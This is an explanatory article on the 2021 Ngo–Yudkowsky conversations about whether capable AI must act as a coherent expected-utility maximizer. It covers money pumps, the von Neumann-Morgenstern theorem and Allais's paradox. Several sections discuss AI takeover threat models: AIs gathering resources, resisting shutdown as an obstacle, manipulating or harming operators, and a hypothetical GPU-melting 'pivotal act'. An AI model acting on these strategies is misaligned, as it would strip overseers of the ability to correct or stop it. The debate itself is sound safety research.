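# Ngo's objection that humans are capable without being coherent consequentialists

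## What consequentialism and coherence mean in this dispute

In conversations with Richard Ngo in September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do very hard things will by default search for actions that steer the future towards some result. Ngo objected that humans are highly capable yet depart from that pattern in many ways, so the first AIs above human level may depart from it too.

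Yudkowsky was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong. Ngo had moved to OpenAI by the time the exchange was published, according to the introduction to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The two chatted by text on Discord on 5 and 8 September, with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares moderating, and Yudkowsky corrected Ngo's written summaries almost phrase by phrase. They talked again on 14 September. The first transcript appeared on the forum LessWrong on 15 November 2021 (GreaterWrong, 2021). MIRI deliberately left the logs raw, so questions cross and some answers come much later than the questions.

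In a note at the start of the transcript of his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky asked readers to report what he replied to whom, and not to announce what his "main idea" is. He explained that what he dwells on depends on what the other person doubts. Soares added that consequentialism seemed to Yudkowsky more like an obvious background fact than the centre of his view. Consequentialism takes up so much of the conversation because Ngo, like many others, doubted it.

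### Choosing by results

Early in the first session, Ngo suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world better than humans do while being much less "agentic". Yudkowsky thought his usual terms had confused people, so he answered by describing problems about "searching for states that get fed into a result function", whose output a second function then scores. Let x be a possible input, such as a chess move or a line in a plan, f(x) the result it leads to, and s(f(x)) the score of that result. The system looks for an x that makes s(f(x)) high. By consequentialism, Yudkowsky means this selection of actions or plans by their predicted results.

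A chess program that searches ahead fits the description. Its inputs are moves, its results are the positions that follow from those moves and the opponent's replies, and it scores a won game highest. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* classes such a program as a consequentialist over a narrow domain and contrasts it with a human player, who can also plan to win the tournament prize, rent a car with the money, and use the car to get a carton of milk. The dispute is about AI that can search across domains as the human does.

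In ethics, consequentialism is the older theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Yudkowsky uses the word in a sense that has nothing to do with morality. A burglar who studies a family's holiday dates before choosing a night is a consequentialist in this sense, whatever he believes about right and wrong. A reader commenting on the transcript traced the usage to a 2007 essay in which Yudkowsky discussed chimpanzees that could choose between two keys. One key opened the first of five nested steps towards food, and the other led nowhere. A chimpanzee had to reason backwards from the food to choose the right key.

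For Yudkowsky, a system can count as consequentialist even if an observer can't find a search process inside it. When he and Ngo discussed a cat hunting a mouse, he pointed out that the cat may be acting on learned habits, with no visible planning step. Those habits all help it catch the mouse because earlier failures adjusted them, "little bits and pieces of catbrain" at a time. He also liked to imagine a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs lead to more paperclips. He considered it the same kind of danger as a mind that wants paperclips, even though it has no thoughts.

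Ngo used "consequentialism" more narrowly than Yudkowsky did. In his summary of the second session, he defined it as being skilled at solving problems and using that skill to choose actions that achieve one's own goals. By that definition, a program that writes a good plan for an imaginary situation is doing consequentialist reasoning but is not a consequentialist. Yudkowsky granted that such a program might be somewhat safer, but replied that anyone could make it dangerous by giving it the real situation. Some of the friction in the transcript arises because Yudkowsky was describing a property of plans that work, while Ngo was describing a property of agents.

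### Expected utility

An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it needs a way to score a spread of possible results. The standard method gives each outcome a number, its utility, which stands for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

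Here o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes of action a, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities given that action, and u gives their utilities. An expected utility maximizer takes the action with the largest sum.

Yudkowsky gives an example with fruit in his Arbital explainer *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose someone values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A stranger asks for one apple and offers to toss a fair coin, then give one orange in return for heads or three plums for tails. The gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple's value of 1, so the person should accept.

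Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, would leave every choice the same, so utilities do not measure an amount of something the person is collecting. They are not sums of money either, since a fifth million dollars usually improves a life less than the first.

### Apples, oranges and going in circles

Late in the second session, Ngo asked what it meant for the parts of an agent's thinking to "work well together". Yudkowsky replied with an example. Someone trades five apples for an object on Monday, trades the object for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. They end up with one apple fewer than they started with, although each trade, taken alone, could have looked fair.

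A little algebra shows what went wrong. Let a be the value of an apple to this person, r the value of an orange and t the value of the object. Nobody would willingly make the first trade unless t were at least 5a. The second requires 2r to be at least t, and the third requires 4a to be at least 2r. Together these give

4a ≥ 2r ≥ t ≥ 5a,

which cannot hold if an apple is worth anything at all. No single set of values explains the three trades. Coherence is the opposite condition: an agent's choices fit together as if they served one set of preferences, so that no choice undoes the work of another. The argument does assume that tastes stay put. Someone whose liking for oranges collapses on Tuesday afternoon has been unlucky, and has not blundered.

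A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. The simplest kind exploits preferences that run in a circle. In Yudkowsky's example, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for onion and then for mushroom at no charge. The diner now has a mushroom slice again and one penny less. A seller could repeat the cycle until the diner ran out of pennies.

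Yudkowsky meant coherence to cover much more than consistent trading. He told Ngo he sees it in a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself, and in a long calculation whose many steps still end in a true statement about numbers. He compared the steps to photons in a laser, which all point the same way although nothing inside the laser enforces the alignment at every point. He argued that training that stops an agent from making the apple trades would leave its parts locally coherent, an "imperfect bounded shadow" of expected utility maximization. He claimed that an agent gets difficult things done to the extent that its behaviour approximates expected utility maximization, even if it doesn't calculate every utility exactly. This is harder to test than a claim about perfect maximizers would be.

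### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and a human exception

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known result linking consistent choice to expected utility. They considered an agent choosing among lotteries, which are options that give various outcomes with known probabilities, and made four assumptions about its preferences.

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never finds them simply incomparable.
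- **Transitivity.** If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** If it ranks B between A and C, some mixture of a chance of C and a chance of A is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence.** If it prefers L to M, it also prefers a given chance of L to the same chance of M, whenever the rest of the probability goes to the same third option in both cases.

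Completeness is more demanding than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The same article illustrates continuity, and how preferences alone can yield utilities, with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. The traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4.

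Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the four assumptions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Choosing the function's zero and unit determines the rest of it. An observer can therefore describe the agent as maximizing expected utility, whether or not the agent ever calculates anything.

Philosophers use separate money-pump arguments to show that an agent ought to satisfy the proof's assumptions. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes these as attempts to show that an otherwise rational agent who breaks a rule would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, even knowing in advance what choices it would face. Yudkowsky calls the wider family of results coherence theorems and thinks they all point to expected utility. Critics deny that the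 results establish this much, most bluntly in *There are no coherence theorems*.

People break the assumptions in predictable ways. The classic demonstration is a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, which Yudkowsky's explainer presents with slightly simplified numbers.

| Gamble | Chance of a prize | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100% chance of $1 million | 0% |
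| 1B | 90% chance of $5 million | 10% |
| 2A | 50% chance of $1 million | 50% |
| 2B | 45% chance of $5 million | 55% |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. Each choice is reasonable alone, but no utility function allows both. With prizes in millions, preferring 1A means that u(1) > 0.9·u(5) + 0.1·u(0). Preferring 2B means that 0.45·u(5) + 0.55·u(0) > 0.5·u(1) + 0.5·u(0). Subtracting 0.5·u(0) from both sides of the second inequality and doubling the result gives 0.9·u(5) + 0.1·u(0) > u(1), which contradicts the first. The two choices together violate independence, because the second pair is the first pair played with probability one half. A consistent person would take 1B and 2B if the extra $4 million would add at least a ninth as much to their life as the first million, and 1A and 2A otherwise.

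Yudkowsky turns this pattern of preferences into a money pump. A switch starts at A, and a coin is about to be tossed. Heads pays nothing, and tails gives the player gamble 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss, the player faces the second pair of gambles, prefers 2B, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player faces the first pair, prefers the certain million of 1A, and pays another penny to move the switch back. If the coin lands heads, the first penny is also wasted.

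The usual explanation is that people value certainty for its own sake. Yudkowsky concedes that feelings about certainty can matter to a person and do not fit the formalism, but he doubts that a minute's comfort is worth much when millions of dollars are at stake. Allais's choices are one of many departures from expected utility theory. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list framing effects, loss aversion, misjudging high and low probabilities, and settling for an option that is good enough. They also observe that alignment researchers accept this about humans but have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced AI will comply with the theory.

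That assumption puts the theory to an unusual use. Philosophers mostly treat it as an account of how people should choose, and economists often treat it as an account of how they do choose, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* draws. Yudkowsky used the theory to predict the behaviour of machines not yet built, and Ngo took human departures from it as evidence about those machines.

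### Why coherence bears on AI risk

Suppose an AI consistently steers towards some outcome, such as a cured disease or a warehouse full of paperclips, and understands the world well enough to foresee what its operators might do. Money, computing power and influence make most such outcomes easier to reach, so the AI has reason to acquire them. It also has reason to prevent its operators from switching it off, because once off it could no longer steer towards the outcome. The AI needs neither greed nor a survival instinct to have these reasons. Researchers call acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown convergent instrumental strategies, because agents with very different goals have reason to do both.

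Both suppositions matter. A chess program chooses by results but searches only the board, which doesn't include its own off switch. An agent that gathers resources on Monday and squanders them on Tuesday would also be less of a threat, however much it knew, because coherence makes the pressure add up over time. But as Yudkowsky writes in his explainer, consistent preferences can be for anything. In his notes after the second session, Soares drew the worrying conclusion that a plan good enough to force history into a narrow range of outcomes must be coherent in some direction, while the theorems don't determine which.

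Soares also tried to explain why an off switch is hard to add afterwards. A plan that reaches a distant target has to correct for obstacles, just as a laser aimed through fog and mirrors would need refocusing and redirecting. For such a plan, an operator who shuts the AI down is another obstacle, so the system would have to overcome nearly every kind of interference but give way to this one. Yudkowsky welcomed the analogy. He claimed only that such a system does not arise by default, not that it is impossible, and recalled a workshop where participants spent several days proposing designs for one, all of which failed.

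## Ngo's objection and Yudkowsky's replies

Ngo raised the objection late in the 8 September session. He understood Yudkowsky to be describing a search process too robust to modify easily, and asked how that fitted with the way people's thinking varies with the culture they grew up in. Yudkowsky asked what he should have expected to stay constant. Ngo listed goals, styles of reasoning, conformity and "deontological constraints", meaning rules such as "do not kill" that a person follows regardless of the results.

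Two days later he wrote the point down in a summary, which Ngo and Yudkowsky published with the log. It refers to AGI, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across domains as people do. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The AIs that matter most are the earliest ones above human level.
2. Humans deviate from the consequentialist abstraction in all sorts of ways. Growing up in a different culture, for example, can make someone much more or much less consequentialist.
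3. Humans are highly capable all the same, so a mind at roughly the human level can combine great ability with large deviations.
4. It is therefore plausible that early AGIs will be superhuman and still deviate strongly. Their deviations need not be the human ones, because developers can push them towards others during training.

Ngo does not state the third premise, but his conclusion depends on it. He claims only that the conclusion is plausible, and he begins by granting that Yudkowsky's argument may hold in the limit of increasing intelligence. A proof that an ideally rational agent maximizes expected utility would therefore not refute the objection. The objection is weaker at the end of the fourth step. Humans show that an agent can be capable while deviating from coherent consequentialism, but they don't show that developers could choose which deviations an AI has. The safety benefit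 depends on that choice, since erratic behavior alone would not make an AI safer.

### Human thinking as a shadow

Earlier in the session, Ngo had asked for the closest thing to real consequentialism in humans. Yudkowsky replied that humans contain fragments of it, which together imperfectly "shadow" the full structure. What people do works, he said, only insofar as it shadows that structure. Humans can find food in quite different environments, so he argued that something inside them must in effect be searching for movements that end in food, whatever else it does. He compared people who wait for a textbook case before they recognise consequentialism to an inventor who thinks an engine escapes thermodynamics because it isn't the Carnot engine from the physics book.

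Ngo tried to locate the consequentialism in the mouse-hunting cat, and suggested that it lies between the visual cortex, which recognises the mouse, and the motor cortex, which moves the limbs. Yudkowsky agreed that the visual cortex probably does little searching, but noted that no animal is only a visual cortex. He called the whole cat a "baby consequentialist" because it reaches much the same result as its surroundings vary. Humans also have learned habits, but they do more explicit searching, which he considered part of why humans have spaceships and cats do not.

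His example of the long calculation makes the same point about limited minds. No one can check a statement against every number, but someone who works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 gets the true answer, 408, because each step follows the rules of arithmetic. A tired person may write 398 by mistake, but such mistakes do not explain how people get the right answers.

Soares compared planning with learning the layout of a maze. A person's mental picture matches the maze only to the extent that they place the walls according to what they observe, roughly as Bayes' rule for revising probabilities prescribes. They may also imagine a wall because believing in it is politically convenient, or leave the far corners blank because it is dark. People are therefore not perfect Bayesians, but whatever accuracy they have comes from the part of their thinking that behaves like Bayesian updating. Similarly, Soares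 thought that the parts of a working plan must work together rather than undo one another, like the light in Yudkowsky's laser, and that the plan is consequentialist to that extent.

This reply addresses the view that humans succeed without selecting actions by their results, which Ngo had not claimed. His objection is about what else a capable mind contains besides the part that selects actions this way. A surgeon's skill lies in steering towards the patient's recovery, but the surgeon also keeps confidences, goes home at six, and would not take one patient's organs to save five others. Describing the skill this way doesn't rule out those other traits. Soares guessed that Ngo might accept the argument about lasers but disagree with the next claim, that only laser-like plans are strong enough to save the world.

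John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented on the transcript of 14 September that he expects consequentialism to produce roughly coherent behaviour, but that a system with plenty of resources can reach its goal without being very coherent, because it doesn't have to be efficient. For example, a company with a large enough budget can let two departments work against each other and still ship the product. If that is right, success at a task is weaker evidence of coherence when the agent had resources to spare.

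### Broken humans and von Neumann

When Ngo brought up culture, Yudkowsky replied that humans are "broken things", and that if a species that worked even worse could have built computers, that species would be having the conversation instead. On this view, humans are among the least capable minds that can build advanced technology, and their faults reflect how recently they reached that level, which makes those faults poor evidence about more capable minds.

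Ngo answered that this mattered little if the relevant AIs are "only a bit less broken than humans". The log marks that message as retracted, so it should not count as his considered position. Yudkowsky still replied that many odd human traits are specific to humans, and that developers who hope for the same traits in AIs may not get them even if they train for them. He also said the deviations already begin to fade within the human range, somewhere between the "village idiot" and Einstein. His example was John von Neumann, co-author of the utility theorem, who was "actually a fairly reflective fellow". Yudkowsky argued that von Neumann did not use all his intelligence on mathematics and science, but also had opinions about politics and thought about utility functions.

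Three minutes after the retracted message, Ngo argued more carefully that if Yudkowsky's account makes certain traits look unlikely, but minds of about human level turn out to have many comparable oddities, then those traits are less unlikely than the account suggests. This version uses humans to test how far the account can be trusted near the human level, without assuming that AIs will have the same odd traits or otherwise resemble people.

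In a later comment on the 14 September transcript, Ngo called the appeal to von Neumann one of the weakest parts of Yudkowsky's case and regretted not pursuing it at the time. A reader of the first transcript disputed the example itself. Von Neumann's habits, as the reader described them, were strange for someone weighing outcomes consistently: he drove so recklessly that he supposedly wrecked a car every year or so, ate without restraint, and was then terrified of dying at the end of his life.

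These are anecdotes about one man, and Yudkowsky had said only that the deviations start to settle down. But he had weakened the example himself in his comment on Ngo's summary. The summary suggested that awareness of utility functions makes humans more consequentialist, and Yudkowsky replied that it has very little effect on people's effectiveness in almost all cases, because humans reflect on themselves so poorly. So von Neumann's work on utility functions is little evidence about how he lived. If the stories are accurate, his life also fits Ngo's conclusion fairly well, because he was among the most capable mathematicians of his century and a careless driver. No one can settle whether more capable people deviate less without measuring coherence across people of different ability, and neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had such a measurement.

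### Whether slightly superhuman AI is enough

Yudkowsky also replied to the first premise. He expected that after AGI arrives, only a few groups would have it for, at best, three months to two years. In that time, someone must carry out what he called a pivotal act, an action large enough to prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. He illustrated the scale with the example of building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the chips on which AI runs. He said he did not plan to do this and had something easier to align in mind. An AI would have to be noticeably better than humans at nanoengineering to manage such an act. If slightly superhuman ability were enough, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do it directly.

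Ngo suggested that AI could instead help monitor every potential AGI project, so that the United States and China could work together without each suspecting the other of racing in private. Alternatively, it could supply arguments and demonstrations of the danger that persuade key leaders to hold back progress. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that an AI able to persuade leaders so reliably would be using superhuman manipulation, which he considered just about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI. He had also rejected Ngo's first suggestion, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered that more dangerous than designing nanomachines.

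Even if Yudkowsky is right about all of these acts, the first AIs above human level could still deviate as Ngo expects. They would matter less, because the world's fate would depend on stronger ones. This reply therefore rests more on views about politics and timing than on a theory of minds. Yudkowsky thought the period of roughly human-level AGI would probably last less than five years, but said he held this less firmly than some of his other views.

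Ngo thought the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default", though he agreed to argue within it. He expected the first such systems to create great wealth and useful science, produce large amounts of data that reward AIs for following instructions, and make people take AGI more seriously. If many such modest contributions can add up, the early systems matter even though none performs a pivotal act. Ngo and Yudkowsky recognised that they disagreed about geopolitics, and Ngo chose to stick to discussing cognition, where he felt he had more to add.

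### Dangerous plans without dangerous planners

Ngo also tried to separate the planner from the plan. The visual cortex recognises objects without picking them for their consequences, and Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't pick plans in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path through time to some outcome, so a system that produces good plans is selecting by results, however it works internally.

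Soares illustrated this with a plan for founding a startup that succeeds nearly every time someone follows it. The plan would need ways to recover from every setback, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weaknesses. Such a plan would be alarming even if no agent-like mind had written it.

Ngo's test case was a program that writes plans only for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky objected that someone could easily give it the real situation instead. He also thought that training on imaginary problems might not produce a system that cares only about them, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it explicitly. And a plan that would kill the program's operators in the imaginary situation might also kill the real people reading it. Soares pointed out that such a program only describes plans,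 whereas the system people fear carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real but said a single line of code would remove it.

Ngo then imagined a planner whose training lets through only the broad outline of a plan, leaving little room for anything adversarial. Yudkowsky replied with a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. He said this program is perfectly safe because it involves no difficult thinking. But a high-level plan that could save the world and that humans couldn't have written themselves must, he argued, come from a system that understands a great deal of complicated reality, and that understanding is what makes the system dangerous.

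Ngo asked whether training could at least get an AI to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finishes the thought.

This is persuasive for nanomachines but less so for smaller jobs. A civil engineer can design a bridge that the client could never have designed, without plotting against the client. Ngo agreed that in the limit of advanced capabilities, one has to reason from the work and can say little about how the system does it. But he was asking about AIs just able to do research beyond humanity's reach, and he thought that how those AIs work still mattered. Yudkowsky's answer again depended on what the AI is for. He doubted that a task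 no harder than designing a bridge would save anyone.

### Honour and the instinct not to kill

When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again on 14 September, Ngo asked what a human's utility function ranges over. Yudkowsky suggested, as an exercise, taking an agent whose choices supposedly violate expected utility and working out how to pump money from it or what money it would pass up. Ngo then proposed an agent with a concept of honour that leads it to turn down money.

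Yudkowsky replied that either an observer can see honour as helping the agent reach some outcome, or optimizing for outcomes other than honour would not produce it.

Suppose a merchant could make $100 by cheating a customer, but would lose $5,000 in later trade if discovered. If the chance of discovery is 10%, cheating has an expected cost of $500, so a merchant who refuses on principle also makes the profitable choice. This is the first possibility, in which honour looks like turning down free money only to someone who ignores the later trade. But if the chance of discovery falls to 1%, the expected cost is $50, which is less than the $100 gain, so a merchant who calculates will cheat while one who refuses on principle still won't.

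Ngo said that people often do not see their principles, such as the instinct not to kill, as means to anything, even though evolution had optimized such concepts into existence. Yudkowsky replied that this was a defect in people's ability to reflect on their own consequentialist structure, not a departure from it. Ngo objected that evolution had shaped that structure for a different environment, so people could remain consequentialists in a new one only if they reflected on the structure or if the two environments were very similar. Yudkowsky flatly disagreed, saying that the behaviour carries over because the coherence underneath it is simple, and simple patterns can generalize across weak similarities.

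Ngo asked whether the instinct not to kill was one of these simple patterns. Yudkowsky said no. He doubted it was even universal across cultures, and said from memory that fights within the tribe account for 40% of deaths among men of the Yanomami, an Amazonian people.

Ngo and Yudkowsky then realised that they had misunderstood each other. Yudkowsky had said that "you" might see honour as a way to reach a destination. Ngo took "you" to be the honourable agent, but Yudkowsky meant an outside observer. Yudkowsky said that he would not have expected that much self-knowledge from anything short of a superintelligence, and that nobody needs to know why 2 + 2 = 4 to count sheep correctly. He wondered afterwards whether he had refuted Ngo's idea in passing, if the idea was that an AI might not know what consequentialism is. Ngo said that had not been his objection.

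Yudkowsky's explanation of honour is easier to accept once the misunderstanding is cleared up, but it is a weaker answer to Ngo. If the results of honour explain only why it evolved, a person who holds the principle now may keep to it even when breaking it would benefit them. An AI with a similar principle would look consequentialist to an observer who knew its history, but it would still behave like the honourable merchant at a 1% risk of discovery. Ngo hoped training could produce this sort of deviation. Yudkowsky's second possibility also assumes that the optimization aims at some outcome other than honourable conduct. Developers can reward honourable conduct directly, so the result depends on what an AI learns from the reward.

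### What training produces by default

Yudkowsky accepts that humans show a mind can be capable without being a thorough consequentialist, and he never claimed otherwise. His claim is about which minds developers are likely to find first. When Ngo wrote in a paraphrase that a powerful AI "will need" a very general search, Yudkowsky replied that very little is necessary across the whole space of possible minds. He also thought it plausible that someone could build a mathematician that is superhuman at formal proofs without being agentic.

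Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that learns to drive red cars. It could in principle be hopeless with blue ones, but he argued that training would almost certainly produce an AI that can drive both. As evidence from human history, he noted that nuclear power gave our ancestors no reproductive advantage, yet selection for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals favoured the same genes that later enabled humans to build nuclear power plants.

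Ngo thought humans acquired that breadth under special conditions. The genome passes on little of what parents know, so each child has to learn it afresh, a constraint he called the genomic bottleneck. Humans also evolved in bodies they constantly had to keep alive, among others who rewarded the pursuit of power. An AI trained on mathematics or science has faced much less of this, so Ngo argued that AIs could be less agentic than people. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck made humans more agentic than they would otherwise have been, but he argued from the same differences between evolution and AI training that human quirks are a poor guide to AIs.

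Ngo's most concrete proposal was an AI trained on experiments that last hours or days. It might reason powerfully over that span but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because its training had not rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky considered such a limit one of the obvious tactics for reducing danger, but he did not think these tactics would remove the danger. He noted that Transformer-XL, a language model trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens (word fragments), later worked with about 4,000. Ngo said that a tenfold increase did not surprise him and that a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little.

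Obedience was the deviation Ngo most wanted to train. On 5 September he had suggested that enough data rewarding obedience would make it about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in humans. People sometimes override that instinct, but he thought obedience of that strength would be "a pretty good starting point". Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximize genetic fitness, an instinct people do not have. He argued that strong optimization for one thing tends to instil other things that were only correlated with it in the training environment. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at. An AI trained on human language might well have a concept of obedience, so the comparison with evolution is inconclusive.

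Humans are a more direct precedent. A reader who mostly shared Yudkowsky's intuitions pointed out that some people readily accept correction and have few ambitions of their own, and could not see why Yudkowsky discounted them. Ngo agreed with the reader. The existence of such people does not show how to train an AI to resemble them, but it is evidence against the idea that deference and high ability are nearly incompatible.

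The remaining question is at what level of ability deviations shrink. Ngo thought there was probably a lot of room between human intelligence and the level at which an AI would decide to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought an AGI at village-idiot level, trained only on domains such as mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and was more worried about the Einstein level. Soares expected a sharp change once AIs could make deep, laser-like plans, though he admitted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had surprised him by how much shallow patterns could achieve. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written on 25 September 2021, starts from a similar surprise, that AIs had solved several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had thought necessary.

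## Whether expected utility theory predicts how capable minds behave

When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, they first discussed an older forecast of Yudkowsky's. He had argued for years that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly become far more capable than humans through recursive self-improvement, using each improvement to find the next. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had focused too much on this one powerful abstraction and too little on how messy such abstractions become in the real world. AI had since made great progress by other means, and Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky now trusted consequentialism too much in a similar way.

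Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed something but disagreed about what. In 2008 he was debating the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would advance quickly, and recursive self-improvement was Yudkowsky's most powerful counterargument. Developers then found a more boring route, using far more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his own argument had been correct but about the wrong subject, which is a different mistake from relying on a leaky abstraction. He compared himself to a company that worries about scaling its app to a million users, perhaps with a sound theory of how to do so, and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app.

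Ngo at first considered this difference mainly semantic. He then argued that a forecast based on a sound abstraction can still fail, because it also needs the premise that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this. Ngo added that the argument from consequentialism to human extinction needs the same premise, and that a surprising revolution in AI makes the premise harder to believe. Yudkowsky thought it reasonable to suspect another surprise, but he said that expecting it to bring particular benefits was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball was a 37.

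This history is a reason to be less confident in Yudkowsky's forecast. It offers Ngo little reassurance, though, because powerful AI arrived sooner than expected and was not obviously safer as a result.

### The demand for advance predictions

Later in the session, Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky considered the Apollo programme much deeper evidence, because evolution had shaped people to run around the savanna and they also went to the Moon. Ngo replied that he wanted successful predictions, because people easily overestimate how strongly old data favour an elegant theory. He thought predictions made before anyone knows the facts were about the only reliable protection against this.

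Yudkowsky said such predictions are scarce because common sense usually already leads people to expect the same things. Evolutionary psychology, for example, predicts that people will enjoy sex, which impresses nobody, even though no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it. Similarly, he predicted that people's desires will differ in strength, that they will judge some events more probable than others, and that they will favour actions with a good chance of getting them what they most want. He also predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to weight outcomes by value and by likelihood, and roughly multiply those weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

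The prediction about AI was made in advance, but it could not yet reassure Ngo. The predictions about people do little to answer his objection, because incoherent people also behave as predicted. Someone who makes Allais's inconsistent choices still prefers $5 million to $1 million and knows that a 90% chance is better than a 45% chance.

Yudkowsky argued that there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some unstated theory instead. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it a bigger problem that expected utility theory had not successfully predicted anything new about either. Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions and was less confident without them, but he compared the situation to being lost in a forest without a map, where one should still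 try to work out which way is north.

### Bacteria and the Bellman equation

Wentworth made an advance prediction about bacteria in a comment on the transcript. Bacteria can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, because some environments are rich in A and others in B. Wentworth predicted that at any given time an observer can assign values to all of a cell's resources, including energy, so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs.

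Suppose each conversion uses one unit of energy, and let a, b and e be the values of A, B and that unit. The cell should turn A into B only if a + e ≤ b, and turn B into A only if b + e ≤ a. Adding these gives 2e ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy is worth anything, so the cell should never do both at once. When A is plentiful, the values might be a = 1, b = 4 and e = 2. Turning A into B then uses up inputs worth 3 to make something worth 4, while turning B into A would use up inputs worth 6 to make something worth 1.

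With two substances, this means only that a cell won't burn energy converting one into the other and back. It becomes more demanding with many reactions, because one set of values has to fit them all. Probability matters for stored resources such as fat, whose relative value should be a weighted sum of their values in the environments the organism might face next.

Wentworth had seen no experiments on whether this holds. He expected some exceptions, since cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. Another reader worried that he could explain away any failed prediction in this way. Wentworth answered that biologists who investigate a failure should find a use of the resource they had overlooked, and that finding none would count heavily against the theory. Ngo welcomed the example. Still, a successful prediction would not show that more capable minds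 are more coherent, because evolution can remove waste from the metabolism of a creature with hardly any intelligence.

Another commenter proposed reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards, as an application of the theory. Much of it relies on the Bellman equation, which says how the values of different situations must fit together:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + expected V(s′) ]

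Here V(s) is the value of situation s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and s′ is the situation that follows. If a player can earn 1 point by moving to a position worth 7 or to one worth 3, the present position must be worth 8. A program can start with random values and correct them until they all satisfy the equation. It then plays optimally by choosing the best action at each step. DeepMind used a method of this kind on Atari games.

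Ngo wanted to think more before deciding how much this supported Yudkowsky. Programmers build the equation into these systems, so the systems' success shows that consistent values are useful, but not that a mind trained in another way will develop them. Yudkowsky himself had told Ngo that it would be "cheap and indeed invalid" to count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction.

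### A crisp theory or an evocative metaphor

Ngo and Yudkowsky continued the argument in the comments, and the log of a later conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky reprints part of it. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating probability theory as the same kind of thing as Newton's theory of gravity, an empirical theory that earned trust through bold predictions such as the existence of Neptune. He considered probability theory closer to arithmetic, a set of valid reasoning steps that observation can't refute. He thought that asking Newton to prove that calculus is powerful would be confused, and that the useful question is how Newton knows that the planets move as his equations describe. Yudkowsky told Ngo to ask, in the same way, how we know that a real thing ends up close to the abstraction.

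Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. He considered expected utility well defined in very limited artificial settings, but thought it might be only an evocative metaphor when applied to a whole mind, as if someone noticed that money flows and applied fluid dynamics to the economy. Similarly, if the investor George Soros says his theory of reflexivity predicts some event, an outsider can't easily tell whether the theory really implies it. Ngo wanted advance predictions for the same reason people ask each other to bet, which is to separate real predictions from explanations made up afterwards.

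Yudkowsky is right that an experiment cannot refute a theorem. But his forecast about AI is empirical, so he still has to answer the question he recommended, which is how closely capable minds fit expected utility theory. Humans are the best available evidence on that question, and Ngo's objection starts from how far they are from fitting the theory.

### When every behaviour counts as coherent

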